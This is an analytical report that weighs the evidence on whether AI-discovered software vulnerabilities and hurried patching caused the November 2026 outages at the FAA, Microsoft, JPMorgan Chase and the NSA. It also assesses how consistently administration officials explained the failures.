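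Lichtenberg reports that an FBI official cited by Fox Business traced the Chase outage to software the bank had released earlier that Monday. This fits the bank's explanation, because new software often brings new bugs. It also makes Chase's outage unlike Microsoft's, where the bug had been in place since July.

In Lichtenberg's account, the official did not explain what the release was for. It could have been a security patch, a new feature for customers or a routine repair. It is also unclear from the timing whether Chase was in a hurry. Banks usually make risky changes overnight or at a weekend when they can, and "earlier that Monday" could mean during business hours or at two in the morning.

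Chase is therefore the outage where AI-made changes are hardest to rule out. A change came a few hours before the failure. That timing fits the contact's theory, but it also fits faulty code written and approved by people. Without the bank's change records, there is no good reason to favor AI over human error as the explanation.

### The NSA: the clearest chain from AI to an outage

There is public evidence for each step in a possible path from the use of AI to the NSA's network failure. Researchers used AI models to look for flaws in PHP, PHP's developers released emergency fixes, the NSA patched systems that used PHP, and its internal network went down. But there is no confirmation that the NSA was installing the fixes for the flaws that AI had helped to find.

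The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) that PHP's developers had released fixes for two critical flaws on 21 October. Security researchers had reported both flaws after audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, so a large number of organisations had to patch at about the same time.

They had good reason to hurry. News of the flaws leaked early, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their own sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but it had found no reports of mass attacks.

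The NSA's network began to fail on Tuesday 17 November, almost four weeks after the fixes came out. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites multiple sources, as well as Clayton, for the link to PHP. Matishak (2026) reports in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* that a person familiar with the outage also said Clayton's explanation was correct. The unnamed sources are useful because the agency itself had spoken only of routine maintenance, but they may all have heard the explanation from the same officials.

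The NSA told employees at its headquarters to stagger their arrivals on Tuesday, and by evening it had closed the site to most of them. The network was running again by Wednesday, but managers kept staggering arrivals because logging in put the most strain on it. That strain came from employees returning to work, so it is not evidence of extra traffic from AI. On Friday 20 November, the agency told staff that it was operating under "normal conditions, with exceptions", according to *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026).

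In the 18 November article, Matishak also wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the vulnerability. PHP's developers release fixes regularly, so a mention of PHP alone doesn't show that the NSA was installing the October fixes.

The October PHP vulnerabilities are still the most likely candidates. They had caused widespread alarm only weeks earlier, and Clayton would have had less reason to mention the discovery of a minor flaw on television. Four weeks is a long delay for an emergency fix, but the NSA may have patched its internal network later because outsiders cannot reach it as they can a public website. That would also fit the agency's description of the work as scheduled. AI probably helped find the flaw that the NSA was patching, but no official has publicly confirmed this.

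Even with that confirmation, AI would have had a limited part in the outage. The models helped researchers find flaws already in PHP. None of the reports describes AI writing the patch, installing it at the NSA or restarting the computers afterwards. The agency's staff could presumably have installed the patch without bringing down the network, since many other organisations had done so.

### What banks, the NSA and senior Democrats told Congress

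Private briefings to Congress may have provided the missing evidence linking AI to the outages. According to a Washington Sun report of 18 November, cited by Perlroth, bank executives and the NSA blamed the outages on fixes for weaknesses that AI had found. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) describes the speakers more generally as industry and government officials.

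If the report is accurate, the NSA told Congress that AI had found the flaw behind the agency's outage, something Matishak could not establish that day. The NSA would know which patch it had installed, so its account would be much better evidence than an outsider's guess. But the public has that account only from anonymous people who described a private meeting to a reporter. If a briefer explained that AI was finding more vulnerabilities, and then that a patch had gone wrong, listeners could easily have assumed the two were connected.

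The banks' part is harder to assess. Chase's software release on the day of its outage could have been a patch for a flaw found by AI, and its public statement about a software bug would still be true. But the accounts of the briefings do not identify the banks that took part or the vulnerability they were fixing. Executives from other banks might have been describing industry-wide pressure without knowing what had gone wrong at Chase.

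The senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees publicly gave similar explanations, with different degrees of confidence. Senator Mark Warner said on Tuesday that what "appears to be happening" with the outages was a consequence of how quickly AI was changing cybersecurity.

Representative Jim Himes of Connecticut was more cautious on Wednesday, saying it was "possible" that faster discovery and patching could cause more frequent outages. That claim is about a trend, and it could be true even if patching had nothing to do with Microsoft's or the FAA's failure. Himes also defended the "breakneck pace" of recent patching as vital to security, and said that networks would always suffer some disruptions, whether from internal errors or attacks.

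Warner and Himes may have known more than they could say, because their committees oversee the intelligence agencies. But neither statement that Starks quotes identifies a particular patch, so the statements are better evidence that informed people in Congress found the explanation convincing than that it was true of any one outage. Himes's statement also doesn't quite support the word "consensus" in Starks's headline.

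Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, went further than either at the House hearing, telling Clayton that the outages were "not coincidences", because attacks were increasing and everyone was "frantically patching systems". Clayton had described much the same situation but called the accidents unrelated, so the two disagreed mostly about wording. Clayton, Mullin and Raia also said they saw no sign of adversaries exploiting the time organisations needed to install patches.

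Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, was not satisfied. He asked for a "red team", a group that challenges its own side's assumptions, to test whether the outages really were business as usual. It would be made up of intelligence professionals and report its findings by 1 December. The request was sensible because most of the public explanations came from the organisations that had failed or from the administration.

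### Testing the two general explanations

The table compares the explanation for each outage with the four ways in which AI might have caused it.

| Outage | Stated cause, and who gave it | Attack by AI | Change made by AI | Extra traffic from AI | Hurried patch for a flaw AI found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Flood of data (FAA); incompatible routers (L3Harris) | No sign of any attack | No evidence | Very unlikely, as the flood stopped when L3Harris blocked two sites | Very unlikely, as the work was a planned upgrade |
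| Microsoft | July bug, less capacity and more traffic (Microsoft) | Microsoft denied any attack | Microsoft denied a role for AI agents; no evidence that AI wrote the July update | No evidence | Unlikely, as the bug was months old |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug (Chase); that day's release (an FBI official) | Chase denied any attack | Possible, but no evidence | No evidence | Possible, if the release was a security patch |
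| NSA | Patching of PHP (Clayton and unnamed sources) | Officials denied any attack | No evidence | No evidence | Probable, but unconfirmed |

The evidence fits the broad version of the patching account better than the narrow one. The broad version is that organisations were patching and upgrading, and some of these changes went wrong. All four outages fit this version if Microsoft's July update counts, but almost any failure would fit it too.

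The narrow form of the claim that AI caused the outages is that organisations were rushing to close vulnerabilities AI had found. Warner described this version, and members of Congress reportedly heard it in the briefings. It probably explains the NSA's outage and may explain Chase's, but it does not explain Microsoft's bug or the FAA's flood. Hochstein's review of that week's incidents suggests the same.

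On the present evidence, a rush to patch can explain at most two of the four major outages, though people used it to explain why so many systems had failed at once. Microsoft's servers and the FAA's network failed a day apart, for reasons with no visible connection to each other or to the rush. *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* (Konkel, 2026) had already reported that officials saw no relation between the two failures, and later findings support them. Some of the outages therefore probably coincided by chance.

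Microsoft said it missed the bug because it had tested on the wrong kind of machine, and it did not blame a lack of time. Urgent patching could plausibly have contributed indirectly, because engineers who spend their days installing security patches have less time to test an ordinary upgrade. But there should be some sign of that, such as a cancelled test or rushed maintenance.

The contact's theory has less support, because it requires AI programs to have changed the systems that failed, and no operator has reported such a change. The theory also involves software being rewritten faster than older systems can handle, and neither Microsoft's failure nor the FAA's seems to fit this. Microsoft's bug was dormant for more than three months, and the FAA's problems followed a contractor's work on a copper line and a router. Mullin had excluded the FAA from the theory by 17 November.

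The lack of reports is stronger evidence against some versions of the theory than others. If a program had been rewriting live software during an outage, engineers would have had to find it and stop it, and any detailed account of the recovery would probably have mentioned it. Microsoft's detailed account mentions no such program. But companies rarely disclose whether a programmer used AI on a particular piece of code. AI could have written the line that failed at Chase, or even the one at Microsoft, without anyone outside the company finding out.

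Microsoft's account partly resembles what the contact described. An automated system made repairs to keep the service running, and those repairs spread the failure from server to server, much like Mullin's "ripple effect". But the system moved traffic and did not write code, and companies have used similar tools for decades. The government's definition of SI is so broad that a lawyer might argue it covers such a tool, since the tool makes decisions that influence a virtual environment, though few people who heard Mullin blame "the SI" would have had that kind of tool in mind.

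Two fairly small disclosures would answer most of the remaining questions. The NSA could identify the PHP vulnerability it was patching, which would show whether that vulnerability was one of the two researchers had found with AI. Chase could say what its 16 November release was for and whether an AI tool wrote the faulty part. Chase's answer would be more informative, because it could support the patching account, the contact's theory or neither.

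## Whether the administration admitted a role for AI, and whether its statements agreed

Officials made most of their statements in public, so readers can judge whether the administration admitted a role for AI without seeing internal records at Chase and the NSA. Those records could show what AI did to the two organizations' systems.

### What an admission needs

A statement counts as an admission by the administration only if an official with the authority to speak for the government makes a definite claim of their own. Suppose a city's trains stop running. If the transport commissioner says new signalling software stopped them, the city has admitted a fault. If the commissioner says only that a friend in the software trade suspects the signals, and that this sounds plausible, the city has not admitted anything, though reporters would have good reason to ask more questions. A train driver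 who blames the software may be right, but cannot make an admission on the city's behalf.

An official could admit that AI helps people find vulnerabilities faster, so organisations patch more often and some patches go wrong. Admitting that AI broke or attacked a system would be much more serious. Similarly, a hospital with a better scanner will find more tumours and perform more operations, some of which will have complications. If the hospital says this, it has not admitted that the scanner injures patients.

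The table applies these conditions to the main statements.

| Official and date | Role given to AI | Definite? | Own voice? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mullin, 16 November | AI changes systems faster than older ones can bear | No; it "kind of makes sense to me" | Mostly the contact's | Cabinet secretary, but colleagues did not back the theory |
| Clayton, 17 November | AI speeds up the discovery of vulnerabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes; the White House published the remark |
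| Rubio, 17 November | Fear of AI-assisted hacking hurries patching, which may cause failures | No; "may" | Known from a newspaper's paraphrase | Yes |
| Clayton, 18 November | None by name; "advancements in compute" speed up patching | Yes | Yes | Yes; he was under oath |
| Taylor Rogers, White House spokesperson, 19 November | None; no sign of "SI-related attacks" | Yes, as a denial | Yes | Yes |

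### Testing the statements

Mullin's interview with Hannity does not meet the first two conditions, because he attributed the only definite sentence about AI to his contact. His authority is also doubtful, since the White House does not seem to have approved what he said. Leeman relays a Politico report that administration group chats "lit up with 'WTFs'" after the interview, which would be an unlikely reaction to an agreed announcement.

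Stan (2026), in *Mullin faces internal criticism over outage claims*, relays a similar report from the news site Semafor and notes that other officials had not backed the theory. The unnamed critics in Semafor's report also complained that Mullin took a government plane to a college football game the day after the ground stop, so some of the anger at him was not about AI.

Clayton came much closer to admitting a role for AI. On 17 November he said that "as a result of SI" and faster scanning, "the ability to identify vulnerabilities has increased". He made this claim himself and without hedging, and the White House included it in its release the next day.

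Elsewhere in the same release, Clayton blamed the outages on organisations that were patching vulnerabilities. Together, the two remarks imply that AI was an indirect cause of outages. The release does not quote him making that connection, but it is easy to infer, so the administration did acknowledge a role for AI.

Clayton described a limited role for AI. He was speaking of a trend and did not say that AI had found the flaw behind any particular outage. He offered the remark as a reason for everyone to patch and report vulnerabilities, not as an apology for what had gone wrong.

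Rubio was more hesitant. Political Wire's *Rush to Secure Systems May Be Causing Failures* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Rubio was "cautious about blaming the rush to use new artificial intelligence models". According to the Times, he acknowledged that the rush to patch systems before hackers could use new AI against them "may be contributing to the failures". These are the newspaper's words, so they don't reliably show how strongly Rubio put it. In the White House release, he says only that fixing a vulnerability sometimes causes "a short-term disruption", and he does not mention AI.

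Clayton became less direct under oath. He told the House committee that "the rate of patching, the rate of upgrading of systems, is increasing" and gave "advancements in compute, and in applications" as the reason. "Compute" means processing power, so the phrase could include AI, but it could also mean faster chips and better ordinary software. Starks noticed that the administration's witnesses never said AI had found the flaws behind the patches, although Warner and Himes, Democrats who do not speak for the administration, had named AI openly.

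The executive order tells officials to say "SI", and Clayton had said it on television the day before, so the order doesn't explain why he avoided the word. He may have wanted to claim no more under oath than investigators had established, and he may also have wanted to avoid another headline about AI after the reaction to Mullin's remark. He did not withdraw his television remark.

Rogers's denial is compatible with Clayton's remark, because a hurried patch that goes wrong is not an attack. Bryan Bedford's earlier denial was broader, covering any role for AI, but it applied only to the ground stop.

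The private briefings to Congress might have included a fuller admission. If the Washington Sun's anonymous sources were right, the NSA said AI played an indirect role in actual outages, not just in a trend. But the White House has not published this as the government's position.

Futurism's headline presented those briefings as an admission that "Yes, It Was AI That Caused the Massive Outages", which leaves out the patches and the people who installed them. Fortune's claim that the White House was "starting to admit" AI's role has a similar problem, though it is defensible if it means an indirect role. Clayton's remark supports that claim much better than the interview Fortune relied on. No official with authority to speak for the government has publicly said that AI broke or attacked any of the systems.

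### Unrelated, but not a coincidence

Rubio said on 17 November that officials had "no reason to believe at all" that any of the incidents were related to each other. Clayton told the House committee the next day that they were unrelated. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, replied that the outages "are not coincidences, and they are connected to cybersecurity".

The two sides' statements can both be true, because they meant different things by a relation between the failures. Clayton and Rubio meant that no failure had triggered another and that no single attacker was behind them. Walkinshaw meant that the failures shared a background in the rush to patch.

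An invented example shows how. Suppose a country has 100 large computer systems, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given week. Suppose also that a failure in one system has no effect on the others. On average, one system fails each week. The chance that exactly *k* systems fail is

C(100, *k*) × 0.01^*k* × 0.99^(100 − *k*)

where C(100, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* systems out of 100. The formula gives a 36.6% chance of no failures, 37.0% of one, 18.5% of two, 6.1% of three and 1.5% of four. That leaves only about 0.3% for five or more, so the country could expect such a week about once every five or six years.

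If a rush to patch raised each system's weekly chance of failure to 3%, the average would rise to three failures a week. The chance of five or more would rise to about 18%, or one such week in every five or six. Tripling the risk to each system would make a week with five or more failures more than 50 times as likely.

No failure has triggered another. An engineer who investigated five failures from one bad week might find a bad router, a software bug and three unsuccessful patches, and could honestly report that they were unrelated. A politician who blamed the rush for that week would also be partly right, because the rush accounts for two of the three failures in an average week. The third would have happened anyway. Someone who knew only which systems had failed could not tell which failures were due to the rush.

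These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has published the chance that a bank or an air traffic network will fail in a given week, or how much the patching of autumn 2026 raised it. The result also depends on how many systems the rush to patch affects. If it raises the risk to 3% for only half of the 100 systems and leaves the rest at 1%, the chance of five or more failures is about 5%.

That version may be closer to what happened in November, because the evidence connects the rush to the NSA's failure and perhaps to Chase's, but not to Microsoft's or the FAA's. Walkinshaw was right that failures can share a cause without being part of a plot, but he went too far if he meant that all of these outages shared one.

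The dispute was partly about responsibility. Isolated accidents would mainly be a problem for the organisations that had them, but if the outages came partly from a nationwide rush, the government could have prepared for it, for example by helping organisations decide which patches were most urgent. Walkinshaw also raised the cuts to CISA, and committee members from both parties pressed Mullin to hire more people there. Mullin said he had no update on hiring.

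### What Trump said

Trump first spoke to reporters about the ground stop on Monday 16 November, as he left for Asia. He blamed "very, very old equipment that had a heart attack", according to ABC News' *Trump says he doesn't take 'any responsibility' for ground stop* (2026). When an ABC reporter asked what personal responsibility he took as president, he replied, "I don't take any responsibility." He praised Duffy and said nobody had been hurt.

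He blamed the Biden administration instead, saying it had connected copper to "glass", apparently meaning fibre-optic cable, and that this was impossible. Networks routinely join the two with equipment that converts the signals. He also said that Pete Buttigieg, Joe Biden's transportation secretary, had "totally ruined" the system. Buttigieg answered that he had left air travel in better condition than he found it.

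Trump had a point about the age of the equipment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in September 2026 that the FAA had struggled for decades to modernise air traffic control. Several presidents, including Trump in his first term, share the blame.

Old equipment is only part of the explanation. The flood of data came from two sites where the FAA was modernising its systems. Duffy said that workers had replaced a system at the Texas site about three weeks earlier, and that the trouble began when they turned on a router in Arkansas. The GAO had warned that the FAA's latest efforts "could be prioritizing speed over costs and air traffic disruptions". Trump can reasonably say that he inherited an old network, but both jobs took place under his administration, which was responsible for how it replaced the parts.

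He had a practical reason to emphasise the equipment's age, because he wanted Congress to pay for replacements. He said he thought "the one good thing that comes out of it" was that Congress would now provide the money. A 2025 law had already set aside $12.5 billion for air traffic control, including $4.75 billion for telecommunications and system upgrades.

Trump made his best-known remark, "It's life", in Manila the next day, in answer to the question about the Chase outage. In the rest of his answer, he said that things like that happen when "you're big and powerful and you have all the money" (Cooper, 2026, *Trump faces criticism as allies press the White House for answers*, Associated Press).

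In context, the big and powerful "you" was probably a bank. *Evidence Is Growing That the Massive Tech Outages Are Trump's Fault* (Tangermann, 2026) presented the remark as an answer about the outages in general, which makes it sound more dismissive than it was. It was still a poor answer, because Trump gave no cause and did not mention what the government was doing, on a day when several of his allies were demanding an explanation.

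By the evening of 18 November, Trump was closer to the official account. When Fox News asked about people stockpiling food and water, he said, "Tell them to relax, everything is good. These are individual events." *Trump tells Americans "relax" after wave of tech chaos* (Backus, 2026) reports that he also promised to tell Americans if there was a problem. He suggested that adversaries would not dare attack because "they know they would be hit so hard". This argument is weaker than Clayton's and Rubio's, because the threat of retaliation may deter a government that expects to be caught but is less likely to deter a criminal gang or an attacker who expects to stay hidden.

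### Whether officials were "flailing"

On 18 November, Tangermann accused the administration of "flailing" and complained that the public was getting information piecemeal from anonymous officials instead of a unified message. The next day Gooding (2026), in *Trump acts as White House press secretary as outages test admin messaging*, made a similar case and added that one reason for the confusion was that Trump had no press secretary. Katie Zacharia had left after five days in the job, and 34 days later the White House had not named a successor. Gooding found that this appeared to be the longest such gap in modern times.

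The charge of inconsistent messaging is fair for the first few days. Duffy and Mullin appeared together in the White House briefing room on the night of the ground stop, but they did not have a unified message and could not say clearly what had gone wrong. That was partly unavoidable, since engineers were still looking for the cause. The conflicting statements on Tuesday 17 November are harder to excuse. Mullin repeated his contact's theory on CNBC, and Clayton gave the patching account on the same channel. The two senior officials agreed that there had been no cyberattack, but they explained the outages differently.

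In a statement to Politico that Leeman quotes, a White House official conceded "the mixed messaging from Mullin" but said the administration had put together "a coordinated response", even from overseas. The official had an interest in making the response look orderly, but the public statements mostly support the claim. From Tuesday, Clayton and Rubio gave the same explanation. On Wednesday the White House published it, and Clayton, Mullin and Raia told Congress that there was no sign of an attack. That evening, Trump called the outages "individual events".

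The date when Stephen Miller put Clayton and Rubio in charge of explaining the outages is less clear. Leeman dates the decision to early Saturday, while Miller was in Manila with the president. But Trump did not leave Washington until Monday, two days after the weekend's ground stops began to ease and hours before the Hannity interview. Tuesday fits better, because Clayton and Rubio both spoke at length that day. If so, the White House chose its new spokesmen within about a day of Mullin's interview. Trump, however, said he hadn't heard that Miller had ordered Mullin off television, according to Raw Story's *Trump claims he's in the dark on Stephen Miller's reported benching* (2026).

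On Tuesday, Vice President JD Vance told Americans on Fox News that they didn't need to build bunkers or stockpile food, because "we don't see a crisis coming down". He caused more doubt the next day by cancelling a talk at the DealBook Summit, an annual New York Times conference on business and politics. *JD Vance cancels NYC appearance as major outages hit US* (Castro, 2026) reports that the organisers learned he wasn't coming only 20 to 30 minutes before they announced it, when Secret Service staff were already preparing for his arrival. His office confirmed that he had stayed in Washington for meetings about the outages.

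The withdrawal made that reassurance harder to believe but did not contradict it. Vance had also said that the government must "be prepared for everything", and even a run of accidental failures in banking, air travel and intelligence would justify a meeting. Castro cautions against treating the cancellation as proof of what officials privately believed. The short notice was the main problem, because people who already suspected a cover-up saw the vice president cancel a public appearance and did not know what he had learned.

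The anonymous briefings are weaker evidence of confusion than Tangermann suggests. One unnamed source told CNBC that officials had "a great deal of confidence" that the incidents came from upgrades, patches and new hardware. That is Clayton's explanation in slightly different words. Tangermann's article does not mention Clayton or Rubio, who had both given this explanation on the record the day before. The officials could still have done better by speaking on the record, because an anonymous source cannot reassure people who think the government is hiding something, and reporters cannot hold the source to the claim later.

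Opponents kept making the charge after the administration had answered much of it. The Democratic National Committee's press release *Trump Administration Fails to Provide Answers to Near-Daily Outages* (2026), issued on the afternoon of the hearing, accused officials of offering "no clear explanation or plans going forward". By then the White House had offered a broad explanation, though it did not fit every outage well. The complaint about plans was stronger, because the only new proposal at the hearing was Mullin's, that companies give warnings voluntarily, and the White House did not announce its modernisation programme until a week later.

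In the other article of 18 November, Tangermann made a narrower and better version of the complaint, writing that officials seemed to agree only that there had been no cyberattack. They also agreed that the failures were separate and that patches and upgrades were to blame, but not on how to describe AI's part. Within three days, officials had said that AI might be overwhelming old systems, that it was finding vulnerabilities faster, that fear of it might be contributing to failures, and that "compute" had advanced.
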